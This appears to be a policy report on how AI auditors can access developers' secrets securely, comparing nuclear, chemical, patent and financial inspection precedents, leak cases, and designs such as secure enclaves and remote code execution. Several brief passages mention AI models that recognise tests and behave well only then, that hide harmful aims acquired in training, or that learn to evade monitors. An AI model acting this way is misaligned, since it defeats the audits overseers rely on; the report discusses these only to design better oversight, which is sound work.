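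The agreement also lets a state draw a boundary around a secret stage of production. Inspectors then measure only the material that crosses it. If 1,000 kilograms of uranium enter and the products and waste contain 999, the inspectors must explain the missing kilogram. They can tell that material is missing without learning how the plant works, although measurement errors limit how small a loss they can detect.

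An AI auditor could use a similar method to look for secret training runs. If a developer's data centres did 100 units of computation and its declared projects account for only 80, the developer would need to explain the other 20. The auditor would not need to know the developer's training methods. But this method cannot show whether a model is safe, because training that gives a model a harmful aim need not cause any discrepancy in the computation totals.

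A state may reject a named nuclear inspector, even after accepting them, though repeated refusals that impede inspections can be referred to the IAEA's board. A state can use this power to keep out someone it suspects of spying, but also to remove an expert. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for Iran. The IAEA's director-general condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it.

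The chemical weapons treaty is better in one respect, because it limits when a state can reject an inspector. An objection takes effect only after 30 days, and the state cannot remove anyone from a team once it has been told of an inspection. An AI developer should likewise be able to object to an auditor who has just left a rival, but it should have to give a reason and should not be able to object during an audit.

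Nuclear warheads pose a harder problem, because the measurements that would prove an object is a warhead could also reveal its design. Scientists have therefore built information barriers, which take secret measurements inside a sealed device and show the inspector only a yes or no. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system for plutonium from weapons. It would check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount, showing a green light for yes and a red light for no. They never put the system into routine use, though Britain and Norway later developed their own barrier.

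An inspector who sees three green lights can conclude that the object contains enough plutonium of the right kind, but not that it is a working warhead, so a host could present a lump of plutonium and keep the real weapon. Both sides also have to trust the device, because it could hide a transmitter that sends out the host's secrets or a switch that always turns the lights green.

One partial solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one to use and take the rest apart before measuring anything secret. If the inspector could recognise tampering, a host that tampered with one of two devices would have a 50% chance of going undetected. With ten devices, the chance would be 10%.

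In an AI audit, a sealed computer could confirm that a developer had released the same model that the auditor tested, or that the model scored below some danger threshold. It would suit questions that the two sides can define exactly in advance, but an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour would need much freer access. The developer would also have to limit how many questions the auditor asked. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can narrow a secret number down to one of 1,024 equal ranges (2¹⁰), so a series of harmless-looking answers may reveal almost as much as the number itself.

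### The Huawei centre in Britain

Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The centre examined the software and hardware that Huawei sold to British phone and internet companies. Its staff held high-level government security clearance, but Huawei employed them.

A parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013. The government kept the staff within Huawei, partly to keep their access to its code and engineers, but set up an oversight board the following year. A senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Other members came from government and the telecoms companies that used the equipment. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters, and repeatedly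 reported no major concerns.

The board's annual reports are better evidence of independence than those audits because they sharply criticised the company that paid for the centre. The 2019 report said that Huawei had made no material progress on problems raised the year before, and that the board could give only limited assurance that the long-term risks could be managed. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some of them old. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. British officials blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

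The centre could learn a lot about the code it received, but it could not be sure that British networks were running the same code. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so disorderly that staff could not reliably reproduce the version customers installed. A dishonest company could exploit this by showing inspectors clean code and shipping something else. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit with one set of safeguards and release the model with another. Comparing the audited and released weights would not reveal this, so an auditor would also need to check the filters, instructions and monitoring settings around the model.

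Boeing also employed the people who checked its work for the US aviation regulator, but they were much less willing than Huawei's staff to report bad news. The Huawei staff worked in a separate centre and did not answer to managers trying to finish a product. Government officials and Huawei's customers sat on the centre's board, which published its main conclusions. Huawei also wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain, so it could not safely shut down the centre after a bad report. One centre is not enough to show which of these safeguards mattered most, but an AI developer that wants to employ its own embedded auditors should adopt all of them.

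Huawei could still have weakened the centre by delaying code, underfunding it or neglecting the faults it found. It could also point to the centre to reassure customers, regardless of what was in the reports. The British government eventually ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027, a decision it announced in July 2020 after new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips. The decision therefore does not show that critical reports alone would have led to action.

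### Reading source code in American patent cases

When one technology company accuses another of infringing its patent, its experts may need to read the other's source code, even though the two are often competitors. Judges handle this with protective orders, which set out who may see the code and how. The federal court for northern California, whose district includes Silicon Valley, has published a model order that shows how this usually works.

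The company that owns the code puts it on a secure computer with no internet connection, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's experts can read and search the code there but may not copy it onto another device. The company's representatives can watch them, though only to prevent unauthorised copying or recording. The experts can request printed extracts that they reasonably need for court documents or testimony, and their side must keep a log of everyone who has inspected the code.

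Many orders also limit how many pages of source code the experts can print. If a program has ten million lines, 500 pages of 50 lines each would hold 0.25% of it. That may be enough to show how one feature works, but it would be little use for rebuilding the product. An AI auditor could read a developer's internal records on site and take away only the passages that support the findings. But page limits would not protect a training method that someone could explain in a paragraph.

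The model order therefore also restricts how people use what they remember. Those who have seen certain technical secrets may not help to write or amend patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. Otherwise, a lawyer could, perhaps unconsciously, draft a client's next patent to cover a rival's unreleased product. They can still do other legal work. A similar rule could stop AI auditors from advising rivals on training methods but still let them audit other developers. This would keep fewer scarce people idle than a general ban on job moves.

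Experts can reach firm conclusions under these conditions because they can search the relevant code and explain to a court what it does. Hosts can still hinder them by supplying incomplete code, a slow computer or poor search tools, and might learn about the other side's strategy by noting which files its experts open. The experts can ask the judge to order better access, and the judge can punish a company that refuses. An AI auditor working under a private contract has no judge already supervising the work and may run out of time before resolving a dispute.

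The arrangement also suits AI models less well than source code, which an expert can learn a lot from reading. Nobody can learn much by reading billions of model weights, so an auditor has to run the model, often thousands of times. A locked room with an isolated laptop would not be enough for that.

### Where an AI developer's secrets are different

The table matches each of a developer's main secrets with the closest precedent.

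| Secret | Closest precedent | Why it may not be enough for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A sealed device that gives only agreed answers | Auditors also need to look for behaviour nobody expected |
| Training methods | A boundary around a secret industrial process | A dangerous aim may come from the training itself |
| Source code and logs | Supervised reading with limited printing | The developer may delete or leave out important logs |
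| Security weaknesses | Vetted staff inside the company, as at Huawei | Outsiders may have to wait for a fix before learning of a flaw |
| Unreleased capabilities | None that fits well | The secret may be the danger that the auditor has to report |

Managed access works best when the secret and the evidence are separate. A chemical company can cover a machine unrelated to weapons, and the inspectors lose little evidence, but at an AI company the secret and the evidence are often the same. If an unreleased model turns out to be unusually good at breaking into computers, that fact is commercially valuable, useful to criminals and what a safety audit should find. Hiding it as a trade secret would defeat the purpose of the audit, but publishing the details could help an attacker.

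A sensible compromise would be to let the auditor see all the evidence and restrict only what the auditor can share outside the company. The public report could state that the model had crossed a danger threshold, while a regulator received the details. If the developer and auditor disagree about whether a secret is relevant, the developer should not have the final say. A vetted third party could review the disputed material and decide, as a judge can in a patent case.

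## Documented leaks of inspection secrets

An inspected firm has secrets, such as an unreleased product, and the inspectors have their own, such as which records they plan to check. Both kinds have leaked. The table covers six cases from outside AI.

| What leaked | Apparent motive | How long it went on | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator's inspection lists, to KPMG | Jobs and better inspection results | Nearly two years | A KPMG partner reported it |
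| Federal Reserve documents, to Goldman Sachs | Success in a new job | About two months | Goldman found the documents |
| Decisions on new drugs | Trading profits | More than three years | Investigators examined trades and a work computer |
| Bank examiners' files | Trading profits | More than three years | Investigators examined trades |
| Iraqi military communications, to US intelligence | Espionage | About three years | Press reports |
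| Internal papers on a chemical attack in Syria | Dissent from the official finding | Several disclosures in 2019 | The papers appeared online |

### Job moves and former colleagues

KPMG had done badly for several years in inspections by the PCAOB, the body that checks American audit firms. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB and then obtained confidential PCAOB information. According to SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules*, Sweet and a colleague, Cynthia Holder, talked about working at KPMG before he left the PCAOB. After he moved, she retrieved notes he had written at the PCAOB and sent them to him, along with other information. She joined KPMG that August. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, later gave her confidential inspection plans after learning that he would not get a promotion.

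KPMG learned from the lists which of its audits the PCAOB would examine, so it could improve those files before the inspection. If inspectors check 50 of a firm's 1,000 audits, a firm with the list can appear careful by improving 5% of its work. An AI developer that knew which logs an auditor would request could do the same. Such a leak could make the audit worthless even though it exposes none of the developer's secrets.

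Holder had recused herself from KPMG matters while she looked for a job there, but she still passed on information. The PCAOB could have cut off her access to files about KPMG on the day she declared her interest. It could also have let only a few people see the full list of audits to be inspected, and chosen some too late for an early leak to include them. The scheme ended in February 2017, after a KPMG partner reported it internally and the firm told regulators.

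The criminal cases took another seven years to collapse. Sweet, Holder and two KPMG executives pleaded guilty. Wada and David Middendorf, who ran audit quality at KPMG, went to trial. In March 2019 a jury acquitted both of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and they stayed free on bail while they appealed.

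Their appeal depended on whether the lists were property, because wire fraud must aim at money or property. The trial judge had accepted that they were, since the PCAOB had spent time and resources on them. The Supreme Court then took a narrower view of property in a 2020 case, and in December 2022 the appeals court applied that view in holding that a health agency's unpublished plans for regulations were not property. Prosecutors gave up in July 2023. In their filing, catalogued as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, they conceded that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. They also mentioned that other prosecutors had dropped an appeal for the same reason in a case about government plans for liquidating banks in a crisis.

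The appeals court sent the case back for dismissal on 5 December 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Courts also threw out the convictions of those who had pleaded guilty. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that Holder's were the last, in March 2024, after she had served eight months in prison. None of these rulings found that the leak had not happened. KPMG's $50 million penalty also remained in place. The firm had paid it to the SEC in 2019 to settle charges over the lists and over staff who cheated in internal exams.

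An AI developer's training method has commercial value, so a court would probably treat it as property. An auditor's plan to inspect certain logs is more like the PCAOB's lists, particularly if the law requires the audit. A law or contract that protects only the developer's trade secrets might therefore leave the auditor's plans unprotected.

Rohit Bansal supervised banks for the New York Fed until he joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Jason Gross, a friend and former colleague still at the Fed, sent him confidential documents, which Bansal used to advise a bank he had once supervised. Goldman discovered the leak that September, after Bansal had shared some of the material with colleagues, and reported it. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

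A cooling-off rule barred Bansal from working on that bank's affairs until early 2015, but Goldman assigned him to that work anyway. Such rules need someone at the new employer to enforce them, and large fines give the employer a reason to do so. A similar fine could deter an AI developer from using what a newly hired auditor remembers about a rival, though such use would be harder to prove than in Goldman's case, where the firm had the documents.

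### Trading on confidential files

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could look up confidential reviews of new drugs. He made about $3.8 million by buying shares before approvals and betting against companies before rejections. FDA rules restricted his holdings in drug companies, so he traded through accounts in other people's names. Investigators put monitoring software on his work computer, which recorded him reading files about drugs whose makers' shares he was trading. In March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

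Robert Brian Thompson examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Between October 2020 and February 2024, he used confidential information to make 69 trades in the shares and options of seven financial companies, for a profit of about $772,000. He also falsely told his employer that he held no prohibited investments. He pleaded guilty in November 2024 to insider trading and making false statements.

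Both men got around a rule that relied on their own declarations. If the Richmond Fed had received account statements directly from Thompson's brokers, it might have spotted his trades within weeks. That would not have caught Liang, who traded through other people's accounts. Letting reviewers see information only about the drugs they were working on would have been more useful against him, because he would have had fewer secrets to trade on.

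A ban on AI auditors owning the developer's shares would be too narrow, because news of a powerful unreleased model could also move the share price of a chip supplier or a competitor, and prediction markets let people bet on release dates. An audit organisation could require its staff to get approval for trades in any company that a finding might affect, and collect statements from their brokers.

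### Intelligence agencies inside a UN inspection

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for about three years. The Americans had hidden antennas in equipment that was supposed to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, apparently without telling the commission.

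The United States had a case for helping UNSCOM to eavesdrop, because Iraq was concealing weapons programmes and UNSCOM needed intelligence from member states to find them. The units that hid the evidence also protected Saddam Hussein, so a single intercepted conversation could help both an inspector and someone planning an air strike. But Iraq had consented, under pressure, only to disarmament inspections. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, later said that the United States and other countries had sought information beyond the commission's mandate.

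The scandal damaged later inspections. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and the reports made the accusation credible. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. UNSCOM was replaced by a new body whose inspectors were employed directly by the UN. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return.

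Blix's rule would suit an AI audit organisation that borrows staff or tools from a government. Intelligence agencies want to know what foreign models can do, and some would like to obtain the weights. The organisation should employ its own auditors, and the developer should inspect any equipment they bring in. Neither measure would stop an auditor who secretly works for an intelligence agency, but limiting each auditor's access would reduce what they could take.

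### The Douma papers

On 7 April 2018, an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed more than 40 people. The OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two months later, an internal engineering assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson appeared online. He thought two gas cylinders at the scene were more likely to have been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. That autumn, WikiLeaks published more documents, including an email in which another inspector complained that an edited draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence.

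The dissenters and their supporters argued that managers had suppressed inconvenient findings and left out people who had worked on the evidence. They believed the public needed to know because the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria over the attack. Russia, Syria's ally, cited the papers to discredit the OPCW.

The OPCW commissioned an investigation, which reported in February 2020 that the two inspectors had breached confidentiality. It said Henderson had played a minor supporting role in the mission and had written his assessment without authorisation and with incomplete information. The director-general said the inspectors were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, with more time and more evidence, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped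 the cylinders.

The later finding makes the dissenters' main conclusion much less likely, but it does not settle whether managers handled their objections properly in 2018. The OPCW also wrote the later report, so it would do little to reassure people who already distrusted the organization. An independent panel could have read the dissent and the raw evidence in confidence, and a short published note could have explained the disagreement. That might have satisfied the inspectors, and outsiders would at least have had more to judge by than a stolen draft and a denial.

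AI auditors will also disagree about evidence. If an audit organisation leaves a dissenting view out of its report, the dissenter may be able to make that view public only by breaking a confidentiality agreement.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

The closest case in AI so far is OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, though nobody has publicly shown that any of them leaked a secret. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, traces the company's investigation to a September article about its new Astra model. The article said Astra's design made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a private messaging app.

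The company reportedly suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found they had switched on disappearing messages in their chats with him. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, so its use is weak evidence of a leak. The setting may also have erased messages that would have cleared them.

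NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI had allowed researchers from Redwood and METR to examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. So a conversation with someone at Redwood could be authorised on one subject but forbidden on another.

The three give different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak points to his communication with METR. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property, and the three researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to Forlini, she says she had been given access for recruiting work and had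 asked the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. METR declined to comment. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. The Democrats' letter called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the public evidence does not establish that they were either whistleblowers or leakers.

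OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner said he had removed the confidential parts of a memo before sending it to outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–28, a timescale Aschenbrenner considered already public.

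Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they decided for themselves what was safe to share. A developer could avoid much of this trouble by naming someone who must approve or refuse requests to share information within a day or two. For audits, it could give staff a written list of permitted subjects and one recorded channel for talking to the auditor. An employee accused of leaking could then point to the record. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo limits what the auditor may publish from conversations with staff (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), but that limit does not specify what employees may say.

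Companies that work for AI developers can expose secrets unintentionally. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access, through a vendor's systems, to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Mercor, a contractor that recruits people to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed that a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source program, had affected it. Hackers made larger claims about what they took from Mercor, but those claims are not a sound basis for policy. Neither the vendor nor Mercor was acting as an auditor, but an auditor with remote access could be attacked in the same ways. Giving each person separate credentials that expire when the work ends would limit the damage from a stolen login but would not protect data already on a contractor's computers.

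### Telling a leak from a protected disclosure

A protected disclosure is one that the law forbids punishing, even if the information was confidential. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an American air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was cancelling air marshal coverage of overnight flights despite warnings of a hijacking plot. The agency later classed the information as sensitive and dismissed him. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the agency's secrecy regulations did not remove his protection, because Congress itself had not prohibited the disclosure.

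MacLean was a government employee, and a private auditor has narrower protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The act extends this protection to contractors and consultants, so it probably covers an auditor hired by the developer. It does not cover disclosure to a journalist, and it offers little protection to an auditor who discovers something dangerous but legal, such as a model that has learned to evade its monitors.

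Whether or not the law applies, a disclosure is usually better judged by its content and recipient than by its motive. Wada was apparently resentful about his career, but a resentful employee can also reveal a real danger. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer switched off its monitoring during a risky test. Sending the relevant log to a regulator is easy to defend. Posting the whole log online is harder to defend if it also shows how to evade the monitors. Sending the developer's training code to a rival is clearly a leak, even if the auditor cites safety as the reason.

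It also matters whether the person first tried to raise the problem inside the organisation, provided there was time and it was safe to do so. The House Democrats' letter cites a report that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the executives replied that testing had to move quickly. The case for going to a regulator is stronger if an internal warning doesn't lead to a fix.

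An auditor who reasonably believes the evidence shows a serious danger should keep their protection even if later tests prove them wrong, because otherwise few would report anything before a disaster. By this standard, even if the Douma inspectors' conclusion was mistaken, that alone would not make their disclosures improper. It is harder to judge whether they had good grounds for the conclusion and whether a confidential route was still open to them.

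An audit contract can make these judgements easier by always allowing the auditor to take evidence of serious danger to a named regulator or independent reviewer without asking the developer. The recipient would have to keep unrelated secrets confidential, so the developer would still be protected.

### Why leak counts understate the rate

All six cases in the table eventually left visible evidence, such as a run of profitable trades or a document in the wrong office. A former auditor who advises a rival in conversation may leave none. Even trades can take years to discover, so leaks from recent audits may not be known yet. Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet about leaks they find, since an auditor that admits one may lose clients.

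If investigators discover only a fifth of leaks, five known cases suggest about 25 in total. It is just as easy to read too much into a clean record. When there have been no leaks in n auditor-years (one auditor working for one year), the highest annual leak rate per auditor that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. If each leak has only a probability d of being discovered, the limit rises to:

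3/(n × d)

After 100 auditor-years without a known leak, the true rate could be as high as 3% a year if every leak comes to light, or 15% if only a fifth do. Showing that the rate is below 0.5%, the figure used in the earlier illustrations, would take about 600 such auditor-years in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Embedded AI auditing began in 2026, so it will not have such a record for a long time.

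The cases cannot establish a leak rate for other inspectorates either. They come from agencies that employ thousands of people, most of whom have never been accused of anything, and nobody knows how many leaks went undiscovered. Counting the three dismissals at OpenAI as three leaks could also make the total too high, because it would treat a disputed accusation as proven.

Audit organisations could get a better estimate by comparing two independent ways of finding leaks. Suppose reviews of computer logs find six leaks, confidential reports from staff find four, and two leaks appear in both lists, so eight leaks are known. Staff reported two of the six leaks found in the logs, or a third. If they reported a third of all leaks, the four they reported suggest a total of about 12. This works only if leaks found by one method are no more likely than others to be found by the second. Both methods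 would probably miss leaks that happen only in conversation, so even 12 could be too low.

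## Secure access for AI auditors: designs and tests

An auditor can test a model without holding a copy of it and search a developer's records without taking them away. The table lists five ways to arrange this, starting with the one that lets the auditor see the least of the company.

| Design | What the auditor can establish | What can leak | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer remote interface | How the model behaves, with some view of its workings | Login keys, answers that help to train a copy, the auditor's tests | The developer to supply the real model; the auditor to secure its network |
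| Auditor's code, run by the developer | Answers to precise questions about private data or models | Whatever the results reveal, and the code itself | The developer to run the code honestly on the right material |
| Secure enclave | How an identified model scored on an identified test | Little, unless the hardware fails | The hardware's maker and whoever guards the machine |
| Isolated room on site | What code, logs and records contain | What the auditor remembers or notes down | The developer to supply complete records; the auditor to be discreet |
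| Embedded work with a staff-like account | How systems and people work in practice | Know-how, including things overheard | The auditor's staff; the developer not to stage what they see |

### Remote access beyond the public interface

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on outside access to frontier models, with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the taskforce's conclusions, which draw on 39 experts. It describes a level of access between ordinary queries and the full weights, at which an auditor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or train the model a little further on their own examples. The probabilities show how close the model came to a different answer, and extra training can bring out an ability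 that is normally hidden.

Even ordinary queries carry some risk. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a similar model on them (distillation), and researchers have recovered part of a commercial model by querying it. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access. A developer can limit the damage by having the auditor modify a separate copy that never serves customers, and deleting that copy afterwards.

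The taskforce based its risk ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert judgement. It acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical, but one of its examples is a real leak. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Meta could not take the files back by closing anyone's account.

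Stolen logins and accounts that still work after an audit ends make every other risk worse. The taskforce recommends physical security keys, access that expires automatically and a check of the auditor's own security before work begins. These measures are cheap and do not weaken the audit, so developers should require them whichever design they choose.

### The auditor's code on the developer's machines

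A developer can run an auditor's program on private material and return the results, without giving the auditor access to the material. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software called PySyft for this purpose. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with EleutherAI, a research group, in which outsiders could query a non-public training dataset without direct access to it. An auditor could use this method to count the documents about a dangerous subject, or to search for material like the documents planted in Anthropic's auditing game.

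Auditors may find it awkward to write a program for data they cannot see, so PySyft provides a mock dataset, with the same format but invented contents, on which they can develop the program before submitting it for approval.

The results can still leak secrets. A program that prints documents reveals far more than one that only counts them, so the developer must check the code or restrict its output. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), OpenMined's tools can also use differential privacy. This method adds random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any single record. It works well for counts over a large dataset but would be useless for finding one incriminating email.

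The main weakness is that a dishonest developer could run the program on a cleaned-up dataset or a safer model. To make this harder, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the dataset before seeing the auditor's questions. The auditor could then visit, check the fingerprint and rerun a few programs in person. This would catch a later substitution but not a dataset that was incomplete from the start.

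In a paper on embedded assessments that the research group GovAI published in September 2026, Charnock and colleagues suggest this approach as a first step towards auditing models during training. The auditor would supply tests, and the developer would run them on intermediate versions of the model.

### How an enclave ties a score to a model

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot normally read. The chip can also sign a statement of which program the enclave is running, known as hardware attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses both, so that neither side has to take the other's word for what happened. An audit works as follows:

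1. The enclave starts a program that both sides can inspect, and creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone may use the public key to lock a file, but the private key that opens it never leaves the enclave.
2. The chip signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint and the public key. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it expected.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
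4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a second statement, which links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a developer could not secretly swap in a safer model for the test. The developer could also serve customers from an enclave, which would prove to them that they were using the model with the published score. This would solve part of the problem at Huawei's centre in Britain, where inspectors could not be sure that phone networks ran the code they had examined. But the developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves, and each update to the model would need a new audit.

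Attestation cannot make up for a poor test. A model that recognises a test can behave well inside an enclave just as it can outside one.

### What the prototype cost to run

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, in an Amazon enclave, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. This kind of enclave cannot use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so they compressed the model to run on an ordinary processor. The table compares the enclave with three other set-ups. A token is a word or part of a word.

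| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the four-core run without an enclave (2.61/0.12). Doing without a GPU raised the cost by a larger factor than the enclave did, but the enclave roughly doubled it again by requiring a larger machine.

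The delay would bother an auditor more than the price. A test of 10 million tokens would cost $580 in the enclave instead of $12, which is trivial compared with the other costs of an audit. But it would take 63 days instead of 14 hours, unless the auditor split it among many machines.

Compression is also a problem because the enclave tests a slightly different model from the one customers use. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The toxicity results were reassuring, at 2.4% for the compressed model in the enclave and 2.6% for the original, a difference of about one reply in 500. Compression did more harm to the model's general knowledge. A sample of 500 is also too small to show how compression affects rare, dangerous behaviour.

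GPU enclaves should remove most of this overhead, though estimates vary widely. Schnabl and colleagues expect a total overhead of about five times with a GPU, while OpenMined's researchers cite a slowdown of under 5% for the GPU enclave itself. Neither figure comes from a test on a frontier-sized model.

### Trust in the hardware

With an enclave, the auditor and the developer don't have to trust each other, but both must trust the company that makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which result to believe. They add that this makes secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

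For example, suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of two enclaves from different makers. If the auditor accepts a score only when both enclaves agree, the attacker must break both to forge it, and the chance of that is 0.25% (0.05²). But the weights are now in two places, so the chance of stealing them rises from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

In 2025 researchers demonstrated physical attacks on enclaves, so someone who can handle the machine may be able to defeat its protection. The prototype's design lets each side reject software with a known flaw, but this helps only after somebody has reported the flaw. The risks therefore depend on where the machine is kept. If it is in the developer's data centre, the weights are about as safe as before, but the developer might be able to read the auditor's test or forge a score. If the auditor keeps the machine, the weights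 are at greater risk. A guarded site run by a third party would be safer for both sides.

Cryptographic proofs are a way to verify a result without trusting any chip. The developer would publish a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Schnabl and colleagues say this is orders of magnitude slower, so it is not yet practical for auditing large models.

### Enclave tests between real organisations

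*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The participants used a GPU enclave in Microsoft's cloud, but the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the secrets.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. If every new program needed such a call, an auditor who wanted to try 40 ideas would need almost 19 hours of everyone's time. Auditors looking for a hidden objective often need to try many ideas, so an enclave would suit them better if the developer approved a general type of program once.

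The pilot also let the outside researcher see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that when many GPUs work together, the timing of their communications might reveal something about the model.

A later test used real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves. Neither institute could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the institutes' unpublished prompts or the model's responses.

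This is the best evidence so far that a developer and an auditor can keep secrets from each other during a test. However, the enclaves ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to protect their prompts from the company they were testing. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models. The largest models need to run on many GPUs at once, and the GPU enclaves available to Schnabl and colleagues in 2025 did not support that.

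NIST, the US standards agency, is also working on this idea with OpenMined, in research meant to inform voluntary standards. Tinfoil (2026), a company with a commercial interest in the technology, proposes "verifiable clean rooms" in which an auditor's test runs on a developer's weights. It points out that even the size of a model's weights can be sensitive. The public record of an enclave audit should therefore contain only what a reader needs to check the result.

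### AI reviewers that keep only a verdict

Enclaves work well for tests that produce a score, but many audit questions, such as whether managers took a safety warning seriously, require somebody to read and judge. An AI model could read the relevant messages in place of a human auditor. The auditor and the developer would agree on the model and its instructions, run it on the private records in a sealed environment, and wipe everything except a short verdict. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shumailov and colleagues that proposes using trusted AI models for private computations that cryptography cannot yet handle.

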